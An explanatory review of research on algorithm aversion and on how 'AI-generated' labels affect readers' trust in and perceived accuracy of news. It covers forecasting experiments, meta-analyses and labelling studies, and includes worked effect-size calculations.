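# Algorithm aversion and AI-written news: what disclosure does to readers' trust, and what disclosure rules can learn from it

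## Algorithm aversion and the question about AI-written news

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on a machine's output when people would accept the same output from a human. Psychologists coined the term to describe how many people prefer human forecasters to statistical models, even though the models often predict better. Researchers have since applied the idea to medicine, hiring, investment, the courts and, now that language models write fluent prose, journalism. Experiments in journalism have repeatedly found that readers think less of an article or headline once they learn AI produced it.

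Whether to classify that reaction as algorithm aversion and treat it as a bias to correct depends on how the term is defined, and researchers use it in at least two senses. The answer matters in practice because publishers must decide what to tell readers about their use of AI, and legislators have begun to decide it for them.

### The strict and the loose sense

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term for choosing a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. By "algorithm" they meant any evidence-based formula or rule for making forecasts, which is much simpler than a chatbot. Their standard case is a university admissions officer who could predict applicants' success more accurately with a formula built on the records of past students, but trusts personal judgement instead.

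They also proposed that algorithm aversion arises because people forgive humans more readily than machines. A driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives twenty minutes late will usually think little of it. If a satnav makes the same mistake, many drivers become reluctant to use it again. In their forecasting experiments, people who had seen a model make errors were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen a human do worse. The strict sense of algorithm aversion therefore covers both avoiding an algorithm that does better and punishing its errors more heavily than a human's. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* summarizes this as a reluctance to use "superior but imperfect algorithms".

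In the loose sense, any preference for a human over a machine counts as algorithm aversion, whether or not the algorithm does better. According to bidt's *Algorithm aversion*, an explanatory entry from a German research institute, early definitions mostly concerned reactions to an algorithm's mistakes, and later studies widened them. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a review of many experiments, uses "AI aversion" for cases where people prefer humans over AI. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020), in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, instead define aversion as a biased assessment. Under their definition, calling readers' distrust of AI-written news "aversion" already assumes that readers are wrong to distrust it.

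In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) leave open whether algorithm aversion is a mistake and sort cases by who performs better. If algorithms generally outperform people at a task, preferring a human looks like a serious mistake, though there may be a good reason to do so in a particular case. If nobody knows which performs better, the preference may or may not be a mistake. If people outperform the algorithm, avoiding it seems right.

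This scheme is hard to apply to news. Once the outcome of a forecast is known, anyone can count the errors of the human and of the machine. An article has no such single score, because it can be accurate but incomplete, or fair but dull. Readers who see an AI label on a headline also usually know nothing about the system's past accuracy. So most experiments on labelled news can show aversion only in the loose sense. To show it in the strict sense, researchers would also need evidence that the AI system reports at least as well as the journalists readers prefer.

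People can also favour algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) gave participants identical numerical advice, but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Participants moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, a pattern the researchers called algorithm appreciation. They also noted that other scholars often cite the 2015 forecasting paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although it is about what happens after people see an algorithm err. As Sunstein and Gaffe point out, appreciation, like aversion, can be sensible or mistaken, depending on how well the algorithm performs.

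### AI disclosure and the disclosure penalty

An AI disclosure is any statement to an audience that AI helped make a piece of content. The shortest form is an AI label, a visible tag such as "AI-generated". According to *More Human or More AI?* (2026), Meta attaches an "AI Info" label that users can expand for details, while YouTube prefers a broader warning, "Altered or synthetic content". LinkedIn relies on Content Credentials, a form of metadata about a file's origin. News publishers mostly use text. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) describes a range from one-line tags to detailed statements that name the AI tools, explain what humans checked and give readers a way to report errors. Designers have also built interactive versions, including a timeline showing who did which task and a chatbot that answers questions about how the article was made.

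The disclosure penalty is the drop in trust, perceived accuracy or engagement when a publisher discloses AI use but leaves the content otherwise unchanged. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found what they call an "AI disclosure penalty" in 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants (abstract reprinted in Lewis, *Selling Advice*, 2026). Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, concluded from the same research that legally requiring disclosure of AI use could bias people against the work. The penalty also extends to visual art. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 565 participants rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the researchers presented them as AI-generated.

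Researchers should measure trust separately from perceived accuracy, which is how accurate readers judge a text to be. Trust can fall while perceived accuracy holds steady, and a study that asks only about accuracy would miss the change. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers found articles with an AI label less trustworthy even though they rated the articles accurate and fair.

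### What "AI-written news" covers

Newsrooms can use AI at almost any stage of producing an article. In the lightest uses, a reporter writes the story and software corrects the grammar, transcribes an interview or suggests a headline. In heavier uses, a model translates a finished article, condenses it into bullet points, or drafts a story from a reporter's notes for an editor to revise. In the heaviest uses, a system turns match results or company accounts into articles and publishes them without anyone reading them first.

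A bare "AI-generated" label could apply to much of this range, but readers tend to assume that it means no human contributed. According to *More Human or More AI?*, this assumption is why such labels lower readers' belief in headlines and their willingness to share them. If that explanation is right, part of the penalty comes from the assumed absence of human editors rather than from the use of AI.

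The kind of AI help matters as well as the amount. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024), an experiment with argumentative essays and short stories, disclosing AI assistance lowered the average quality ratings, especially when the AI had generated new content. The experiment did not test news, but its result is a reason to be careful when comparing experiments, because one team may call an article "AI-written" that another would call "AI-assisted". *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* notes that the EU's AI Act requires transparency for AI-generated images, audio and video but exempts text that has gone through human editorial review, so two articles with the same wording can have different legal positions.

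### Three claims that people run together

The idea that readers are biased against AI-written news, and that better disclosure could correct this, combines three claims: that readers rate news lower when it carries an AI label, that they are wrong to do so, and that changing the disclosure would change their response. Evidence for one of these claims does not settle the other two.

Readers who rate news lower when it is labelled as AI-written could be right to do so. If outlets that automate their articles also check them less, a reader who cannot verify the facts in a story has good reason to treat the label as a clue about the checking. In an experiment, a lower rating for one label looks irrational because the text is the same under both, but each participant usually sees only one version and does not know that the other group has the same words. Even the most suggestive results do not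 rule out this explanation. People have rated news articles more highly when told that a human wrote them than when told that a computer did, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that this happened even where the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility with readers who did not know the source. That looks like a mistake, but the readers who did not know the source were still giving their impressions, and a fluent article can impress people and have its facts wrong.

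Readers can misjudge AI-written news even when a disclosure label leaves the average rating unchanged. Some may wrongly believe that AI systems cannot report a council meeting accurately, but overlook the small label above an article and rate it like any other. Others may trust automated text more than its record warrants.

Whether disclosure can change readers' responses is a separate question. One wording might lower trust and another raise it, so that the average across wordings shows no penalty even though the wording matters. It is also possible that readers' distrust is mistaken but no wording reduces it. A well-designed disclosure could also remove a penalty that was justified, so a rise in trust is evidence of a better disclosure only if trust was too low to begin with. For example, a publisher might find that a warm paragraph about "human oversight" restores trust in articles that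 an editor has barely glanced at, which would leave readers worse informed than before.

### What each kind of study can show

Most of the evidence on labels comes from survey experiments. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, show every group the same text with a different label, and then ask questions. Because the groups are random, a difference in their average ratings that is too large to be luck must come from the label. The experiments are a weaker guide to ordinary reading, since participants are often paid to read an article they did not choose, on a page where there may be little to notice besides the label. The surrounding content can matter too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a "Replicant Effect", in which the trust penalty emerges when people believe that some of the content around them comes from AI and some does not.

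A field experiment randomly assigns people to different conditions in a real setting. For example, a newspaper might show a disclosure to a random half of its visitors and count how many in each half click, subscribe or leave. This measures how readers behave, which is what a publisher most wants to know, but it reveals much less about why, because visitors who leave do not give their reasons. The results also come from one outlet's audience and may not apply to others.

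A meta-analysis converts the results of many experiments to a common scale, averages them, and checks whether they differ by topic or method. Pooling can show that an effect recurs beyond one laboratory, but it cannot correct flaws in the original studies. The psychologist Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that such averages may still be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings and leave null results unpublished. The average may also combine reactions to very different things. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pools 440 results from 76,142 participants, concerns consumers' responses to AI in general, so its average is not an estimate for news. It also reports smaller effects in studies with greater ecological validity, meaning those that more closely resemble real life,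 and this finding is relevant to interpreting news experiments.

### Cohen's d, with a worked example

The common scale in most of this research is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here is a pooled figure for the spread within the two groups. Dividing by it lets researchers compare a study that used a seven-point scale with one that used a nine-point scale.

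The average effect in *Not all AI is created equal* is d = −0.21, where the minus sign means people responded less favourably to AI. Suppose two groups rate their trust in the same article from 0 to 10. Readers who believe a journalist wrote it give it an average of 6.42, and readers who believe an AI system wrote it give it 6.00. If the standard deviation in both groups is 2, the difference of 0.42 points is 0.21 standard deviations.

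*Otras formas de entender la d de Cohen* (Ventura-León, 2018) gives formulas that convert Cohen's d into quantities that are easier to picture. The formulas use Φ(x), the share of a standard bell curve below x.

- **Overlap of the two groups' answers:** 2 × Φ(−d/2). For d = 0.21 this is 2 × Φ(−0.105), or about 92%.
- **Chance that a random person rating the human source scores it above a random person rating the AI source:** Φ(d/√2). For d = 0.21 this is Φ(0.148), or about 56%. The √2 is there because the gap between two random people varies more than one person's answer does.

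With no effect, the figures would be 100% and 50%. An effect of 0.21 is therefore real but hard to see in any one reader. Someone guessing from a single rating which label that reader had seen would do only slightly better than chance.

Both conversions assume that answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (*Not normal*, 2026) simulated data that broke these assumptions and found that d stayed fairly accurate, while the overlap and the probability could be very inaccurate. Trust ratings often bunch at one end of the scale, so 92% and 56% are best taken as approximations.

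Researchers commonly call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, following benchmarks from the statistician Jacob Cohen. Lakens calls these cut-offs arbitrary and gives the example of a programme that reliably reduces suicides, where an effect of only 0.1 would still matter. He recommends comparing an effect with others in the same field and working out its practical consequences.

For a newspaper, those consequences depend partly on how the effect is spread across readers, which d does not measure. In the example above, the average would fall by 0.42 points if every reader lowered their rating by 0.42, or if 21 readers in 100 lowered theirs by two points and the other 79 did not react to the label. In the second case, the publisher has a small group of readers who may cancel their subscriptions, and the average rating does not identify them.

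## Decision experiments: when people reject or prefer algorithms

Research on algorithm aversion began with forecasting tasks, because researchers can let people watch a model make mistakes, offer to pay them for accurate forecasts, and see whether they still rely on the model.

### Betting on a model after seeing it err

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies of this kind. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers at a business school. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted each applicant's success as a percentile relative to classmates. The percentile combined grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the first employer and career progress after two years. Participants also learned that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions,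 using the records of hundreds of earlier students.

Most participants first practiced on 15 applicants with no money at stake, and the researchers randomly varied what they saw. Some made their own forecasts and then learned the true results, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and some did both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all of the next ten applicants, with a dollar paid for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

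The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts in the practice round were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own forecasts turn out wrong had no comparable effect on how often they chose to rely on themselves.

The pattern recurred in two online studies with 1,446 participants, who ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. Human forecasts were off by nearly twice as much as the model's, yet people who had seen the model's forecasts still chose it less often than people who had not. The pattern also held when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so attachment to one's own judgement cannot fully explain it.

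Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the human and the model forecasts, and 610 of them (83%) saw the model do better. Even they tended to avoid the model. Among them, the drop in bets on it was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison, but not in the smaller airline study.

Inflated expectations may explain part of the drop. In the larger airline study, people who had skipped the practice expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place about 17. The model could place 6, and they could place about 2. People who had seen the model's forecasts expected about 15 from it, and those who had seen only their own expected about 8 from themselves. Experience therefore roughly halved both estimates, but it reduced only the bets on the model.

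For news, the closest parallel to the practice round is a published correction. If the result carries over, an outlet that corrects an error in an automated article should lose more trust than one that corrects the same error by a reporter. This prediction does not cover readers' first reaction to an AI label, because they have not yet seen the system make a mistake. In these studies, people who had not seen the model make mistakes either favoured it or were about evenly split, as Logg and colleagues point out.

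### Letting people adjust the forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same team (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model's forecasts if they had some control over them. They asked 288 people to predict school students' percentiles on a maths test and told them that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among participants who had to take the forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used them. The share was 76% among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Both groups with some control also made smaller errors and earned more money than the group without it.

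People were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In an online study with 816 people, 47% accepted a model they could not alter. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and was 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. People with the limit of 2 moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

A third study, with 818 people, tested whether this willingness lasts with experience. Participants made a round of forecasts, learned how large their errors had been, and chose a method for a second round. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model at least in part. Of those who had been free to adjust it in the first round, 30% chose to use it unaltered in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not.

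People seem to want some say over any imperfect adviser, not just a machine. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues gave some participants a model's forecasts and others another person's, and told everyone that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles. The chance to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised use of the model's from 46% to 69%, and use of the other person's from 21% to 41%. With the stated accuracy held equal, participants were also more willing to rely on the model than on the person.

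Newspaper readers cannot adjust an article before relying on it, but an editor can. A publisher might hope that a line about editorial review would reassure readers in the same way. These experiments do not test whether it would, because the participants made the adjustments themselves.

### When people give algorithms more weight

Logg and colleagues measured something finer than a choice between two forecasters. Their participants made an estimate, received advice, and then made a final estimate. The measure is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

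weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On this scale, 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, and all received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to other people (d = 0.42). Both descriptions were truthful, since the advice was an average of many people's guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. When participants forecast songs' chart positions, the averages were 0.37 for the algorithm and 0.21 for other people. Participants even preferred the algorithm when predicting how attractive,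 funny and enjoyable one stranger would find another, with averages of 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for other people.

Specialists did not predict this result. The team showed the matchmaking experiment to 119 researchers, recruited mainly through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement and decision-making, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's.

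People's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. The team used the airline task from the 2015 studies, without the practice round, and asked 403 people whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore overconfidence, which also leads people to discount human advice.

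Seventy US national security professionals, who made forecasts as part of their work, gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, they ignored more of it than ordinary online participants did, and so were less accurate on three forecasts about politics and business.

These results fit with the 2015 studies, since nobody in Logg's experiments saw the algorithm fail before using its advice. They are harder to apply to journalism because the human advisers were other participants, either a crowd or one unnamed person. Preferring a calculation to a stranger's guess doesn't require much trust in the calculation. A reader who sees an AI label compares the system with a professional reporter.

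### Subjective and objective tasks

The kind of task may also matter. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks with measurable facts. Subjective here means open to interpretation and dependent on opinion or intuition. The evidence comes from four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000.

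Boston University's summary of the paper, also titled *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), describes the two field studies, which used Facebook advertisements. In the first, the advertisements offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. People clicked more on dating advice from a human, but the source made no difference for financial advice. In the second, both advertisements offered dating advice from an algorithm, but one added that objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose whom to date. That version drew more clicks, so how objective a task seems depends partly on how it is presented.

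In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) attribute people's reluctance to use algorithms for subjective tasks to a belief that algorithms are less effective at them. They describe this belief as increasingly inaccurate and recommend showing people evidence of the algorithm's performance. They also report that making an algorithm seem more able to understand emotions increased its use for subjective tasks.

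This result seems to conflict with the matchmaking experiment, where people preferred an algorithm in what looks like the same domain. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Logg's participants predicted somebody else's taste as a number between 1 and 100 and had no romantic stake in the answer, while the Facebook users were considering help with their own love lives. A topic such as "dating" or "politics" is probably too broad a category for predicting whether people will accept an algorithm.

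If this holds for newspapers, readers should mind AI less in a table of election results than in a column about what the results mean. A publisher could also influence readers' reactions by presenting a story as the output of a calculation, whether or not the story warrants that description.

### Capability and personalisation

Because some studies find that people reject algorithms and others find that people prefer them, researchers have tried to identify when each happens. *AI aversion or appreciation?*, published in *Psychological Bulletin*, proposes that people consider whether AI seems more capable than humans at the task and whether the task seems to call for treating someone as an individual. The review pools 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI when it seemed more capable and personalisation seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27, 95% confidence interval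 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases, they favoured humans (d = −0.50, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37).

By the conversion for Cohen's d given earlier, a d of 0.27 means that a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time. At −0.50, the human's rating would be higher about 64% of the time.

The supplement to *AI aversion or appreciation?* separates the conditions further. In one check, the researchers split the studies at the median on each dimension and obtained these averages, where positive numbers favour AI:

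| | Less need for personalisation | More need for personalisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.20 | −0.36 |
| **AI seems less capable** | −0.70 | −0.40 |

Most news articles belong in the left-hand column, because every reader gets the same text. That column also has the widest gap in the table, from 0.20 to −0.70. If the framework is right, readers' response to an AI label should depend heavily on whether they think AI can do that kind of reporting. They would consider it far more capable of reporting a company's quarterly figures than of interviewing a grieving family.

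The −0.70 is uncertain, because the corresponding average was −0.47 when the researchers removed eight outlying effects from their main analysis. Results also vary a great deal within each cell. Even in the cell most favourable to algorithms, the range that should contain 80% of new studies' effects runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so some experiments would still find that people prefer humans.

The supplement gives less support to a simple division between analytical and emotional tasks. Thirteen coders rated how much each of 93 decision contexts involved logical reasoning and how much it involved emotion. Replacing one or both of the original dimensions with these ratings did not identify the conditions under which people significantly favour AI. This suggests that perceived capability matters more, but it does not refute Castelo and colleagues, because "analytical" is not quite what they meant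 by "objective".

The review's list of studies includes at least five articles on computer-written news, published between 2014 and 2021, but they are a small part of the total. The newest article on the list dates from 2022, so the pooled results mostly reflect reactions to older systems than those newsrooms now use to write text.

### Has aversion declined?

*Not all AI is created equal*, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, reports that aversion to AI has weakened over time. The overall average effect was −0.21, but it was −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the more recent studies, the average for cognitive responses, such as judgements of competence or performance, was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The averages for feelings about AI and for behavioural responses remained negative, at −0.17 and −0.19 respectively.

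This comparison between periods gives some reason to hope that familiarity will solve the problem, but it does not show that individual people changed their minds, because each period contains different experiments with different tasks, systems and participants. The "recent" studies also end in 2023, and both AI and public opinion of it have changed a good deal since then.

The type of comparison helps to explain Logg's results. On average, people favoured the human when the human was an expert (d = −0.27), but had almost no preference when the human was not (d = 0.01). They also favoured the human over AI systems with extensive autonomy (d = −0.28). When the AI had limited autonomy, their preference for the human was much smaller and could easily be due to chance (d = −0.05).

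Zehnle and colleagues report smaller effects in more realistic studies, but the pattern is weak when features of realism are examined individually. Studies that observed behaviour averaged −0.14, against −0.23 for the rest, and studies with real incentives averaged −0.16, against −0.22, but neither difference was statistically significant. Field studies showed no reduction, averaging −0.25, though they supplied only 21 of the 440 effects.

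Effects also vary widely around the overall average. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably lie, runs from −1.20 to 0.78, so a new experiment could show strong aversion or strong appreciation without contradicting the meta-analysis.

### Saying and doing

The two large reviews suggest different answers to whether people are more favourable to AI in what they say or in what they do. *AI aversion or appreciation?* reports that appreciation is stronger when studies measure attitudes than when they measure behaviour. If so, a newspaper that relied on surveys would be too optimistic about readers' reactions. The other review's finding that aversion shrinks in more realistic studies implies the opposite, that surveys exaggerate how much readers will object.

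Part of the conflict may come from different definitions of "behaviour". Zehnle and colleagues classify 131 effects as behavioural responses, but only 67 effects come from studies with a behavioural measure. Many of the others are presumably stated intentions, such as willingness to use a service, which one review could count as behaviour and another as an attitude.

The reviews also contradict each other on robots. The *Psychological Bulletin* review found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for intangible algorithms, while Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to robots were the most negative (−0.83, based on 13 effects). Robots have little to do with news, but the contradiction is a reason for caution about such comparisons, because they depend heavily on which studies a team includes.

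*When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, an American Marketing Association summary of another meta-analysis, separates bystanders, who evaluate content without acting on it, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow a recommendation. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content. For example, a person might rate an AI-written health plan as highly as a doctor's but be willing to follow only the doctor's.

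A news reader can be a bystander or someone with a decision to make. Someone reading about a council meeting in another city is close to a pure bystander. Someone who reads that a medicine they have at home has been recalled must decide whether to believe the article and act. Most news is closer to the first case, and so are most experiments, in which participants just read an article and rate it.

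On that basis, labels should do little harm in news experiments, but those experiments have repeatedly found a penalty. One possible reason is that readers always judge the publisher as well as the text, and decide whether to return, share the article or pay for a subscription. These decisions differ from the decision to follow advice. Another possible reason is that a study can find no significant difference across many kinds of content even when there is a real difference in one of them.

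AMA reports that the preference for human advice weakened when the matter felt distant or had little personal relevance. *When it really matters* (2026) similarly describes a laboratory experiment in which people became less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was particularly important, even if the algorithm was recognisably better than a human expert. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was also more negative for high-stakes tasks than for low-stakes ones (−0.28 against −0.17), but the difference was not statistically significant.

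### Interventions against aversion

If aversion varies this much with circumstances, changing the circumstances might reduce it. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments testing ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The interventions reduced it with an average effect size of 0.23, which is small by the usual benchmarks.

The researchers sorted interventions by whether they changed the human, the algorithm or the setting in which the two interact. Changes to the setting worked best, with a medium-sized effect of 0.55 (Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a small correction for sample size). The approaches they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms, much as the second Facebook test did.

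A newspaper could copy either of these in a disclosure, by saying that most subscribers find its automated match reports useful or by explaining that the software works from official results. The 0.55 covers settings in which people were deciding whether to rely on an algorithm, often for a task with a correct answer, so it does not estimate what such a line would achieve. Knowing that a report comes from official results helps readers judge its accuracy much more than knowing that it is popular.

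### What to expect from labels on news

The decision research supports two predictions about news, both uncertain because the results vary so widely. An AI label should reduce readers' trust less in routine, data-based reports than in stories that seem to require judgement or human contact. Labels that describe limited AI assistance should reduce trust less than labels that imply AI did everything.

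Both large reviews also found that people responded less favourably to AI when the same people judged both humans and AI than when separate groups judged each. Logg and colleagues, however, found that people still preferred the algorithm when offered a direct choice, with 75% taking its advice over another participant's. If the reviews are right, an experiment that shows each person a single labelled article could understate the penalty on a homepage that shows labelled and unlabelled stories together.

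In the recent studies that Zehnle and colleagues pooled, people no longer rated AI as less competent on average, but they still felt less favourable towards it. If news follows that pattern, an AI label should lower trust or liking more than it lowers perceived accuracy. A large fall in perceived accuracy would suggest that readers treat news differently from most of the tasks in this research.

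## News experiments: what an "AI-generated" label does to trust and perceived accuracy

Researchers began testing labels on automated news several years before ChatGPT, when "robot journalism" mostly meant software that slotted match results or company earnings into prewritten sentences. Graefe, Haim and colleagues (2018) asked 986 people to rate two articles and found that they gave slightly higher ratings to articles presented as a journalist's work, regardless of who had written them. Graefe and Bohlken (2020), in *Automated Journalism*, pooled 12 such studies with 4,473 participants. People found the same text more credible under a human byline than under a computer byline (d = 0.5), but found human-written and computer-written texts equally credible when there was no byline (d = 0.0). Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022), in *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed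 Less*, found that attributing a headline to an "AI reporter" was also enough to make people believe it less.

The direction of the early results is more dependable than their size. Graefe and Bohlken report that a human byline improved the readability of an identical text by d = 1.8, and that the gap reached 5.1 when readers compared different texts with truthful bylines. A gap of 5.1 would mean that the two groups' ratings overlapped by about 1%, which is implausible for any two news articles. Graefe, Haim and colleagues, whose experiment was the largest of the 12, had described the byline's effect as small. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, Wang and Huang's review of 30 experiments, also found only a small loss of credibility.

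### The perceived accuracy of headlines

Longoni and colleagues showed 4,034 Americans real headlines and photographs, mostly about the pandemic, from March to May 2020. One headline was about Donald Trump's name appearing on stimulus cheques. Participants read that AI reporters were algorithms that turn data into news with little or no human involvement, then rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4.

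In the larger of two experiments, each person saw either AI tags or human tags, and the AI tag lowered the average rating by 0.076 points on a four-point scale. In the other, each person saw both kinds of tag, and the drop was 0.145 points. Dividing by the standard deviation of individual ratings gives d = 0.07 and d = 0.14. The paper describes these drops as 7.6 and 14.5 percentage points, which makes them sound much larger, but its regression tables show that they are fractions of a scale point.

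The penalty was small but appeared for 41 of the 42 headlines in the first experiment and for every headline in the second. It was larger when people saw both tags, as the reviews of decision experiments would predict, but the two experiments also differed in their participants and some of their headlines.

A drop of a tenth of a point is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, compared the AI label with one marking a headline as false. Their first study ran from 31 August to 4 September 2023. In it, 1,976 Americans each saw 16 headlines that looked like Facebook posts but named no outlet. Half of the stories were true and half false, and ChatGPT had written an alternative headline for each from the full article. Every participant saw eight human and eight AI headlines, in one of five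 conditions:

- No headline had a label.
- All eight AI headlines had an AI label.
- Only four of the eight AI headlines had one.
- Four AI headlines had one, and so did four human headlines, wrongly.
- Every false headline had a "false" label, and there were no AI labels.

Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the other half rated how likely they were to share them, both on six-point scales. When all the AI headlines had labels, they scored 0.17 points lower than the same headlines without labels. The drop was 0.21 points for accuracy and 0.12 for sharing, though the drop in sharing could be due to chance.

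Altay and Gilardi report that the AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points overall, and the "false" label by 9.33. They appear to have divided each drop by the number of points on the scale, since the "false" label lowered ratings by 0.56 and 0.56 / 6 is 9.33%. Readers evidently took "AI-generated" as a reason for some doubt, but not as a statement that the headline was false.

Mistakenly labelling human-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on the comparison group. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of real AI headlines by a similar amount, 0.21 points, so the quality of the writing cannot explain the drop. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals. The label therefore left AI headlines roughly level with unlabelled human ones.

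Participants who had seen AI labels trusted news and journalists as much as those who had not, and they rated unlabelled headlines no differently. Most participants (62.3%) thought that an AI label would make them see a headline as less true, so the lower ratings of labelled headlines may be judgements that many readers would defend if challenged, not biases they are unaware of. A second study in March 2024, which included British participants, found a smaller drop in perceived accuracy, of 0.12 points.

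### A full article and a national sample

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a whole article in mid-2024. This gave them more to judge than a headline with no outlet, which leaves readers little to go on besides the label. The survey panel recruits people from a random sample of addresses, so the results should describe the British public better than results from people who sign up for paid online surveys.

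The article looked like a BBC News page and described a Welsh trial of universal basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. Half of the participants saw a version that ended with an AI icon and the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The label lowered participants' confidence in the article's accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale.

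Converting this to Cohen's d requires a standard deviation. With two groups of about equal size, the standard error of the unweighted difference (0.029) implies one:

SD ≈ 0.029 × √3,861 / 2 ≈ 0.90

d ≈ 0.163 / 0.90 ≈ 0.18

Some participants read a version that gave only the arguments for basic income, while others read a balanced one. The one-sided version lowered confidence in the article's accuracy by 0.101 points, and the "AI-generated" label lowered it by at least as much.

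The label also made people slightly less interested in learning about basic income, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation. Wang and colleagues suggest that support depends on political views too settled for one article to change.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether knowing about AI changes the reaction to the label. At the time, 53% of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. Half of the participants therefore first read a short briefing explaining that the technology can produce human-like writing and that online news media had started to use it. The label lowered confidence by 0.243 points among people who had not read the briefing and by only about 0.08 among those who had. The researchers had expected the briefing to increase the penalty.

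Their explanation is that the briefing made AI seem more normal. The regression tables suggest that it also made people warier of the unlabelled article. In the unweighted analysis, the briefing raised confidence in the labelled article by 0.110 points and lowered confidence in the unlabelled one by 0.116, so about half of the narrowing of the gap came from the drop for the unlabelled article. In the weighted analysis, which represents the British population, that share is about a third, and the drop could be due to chance.

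People who have just learned that news sites use AI may well become suspicious of articles without a label. *Echoes of Doubt: Exposure to Information About Generative AI Decreases Believability of News* (2025) found that such information made people less likely to believe news. A publisher that explains its use of AI could therefore narrow the gap in trust between labelled and unlabelled articles without gaining any trust overall.

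### Trust in the outlet

In *Or They Could Just Not Use It?*, Toff and Simon (2024) asked readers about the publisher as well as the article. Each of the 1,483 American participants read one of three stories generated by HeyWire AI, a Californian start-up. The stories were about the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries, and the criminal case against Hunter Biden. The fieldwork probably took place in autumn 2023, since the stories are dated 5 September and a preprint appeared on 1 December.

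The byline named an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". A random half of the participants saw a label above the story disclosing the use of AI, and a random half saw a list of linked sources below it. As Altay and Gilardi point out, the label described a fully autonomous system that needed no human prompting. The experiment therefore tested reactions to complete automation, which is rare at established newspapers.

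On a scale from 0 to 10, people who saw no label gave the outlet an average of 5.9 for trustworthiness (standard deviation 2.3), and people who saw one gave it 5.5 (standard deviation 2.4). The pooled standard deviation is about 2.35, so:

d ≈ (5.9 − 5.5) / 2.35 ≈ 0.17

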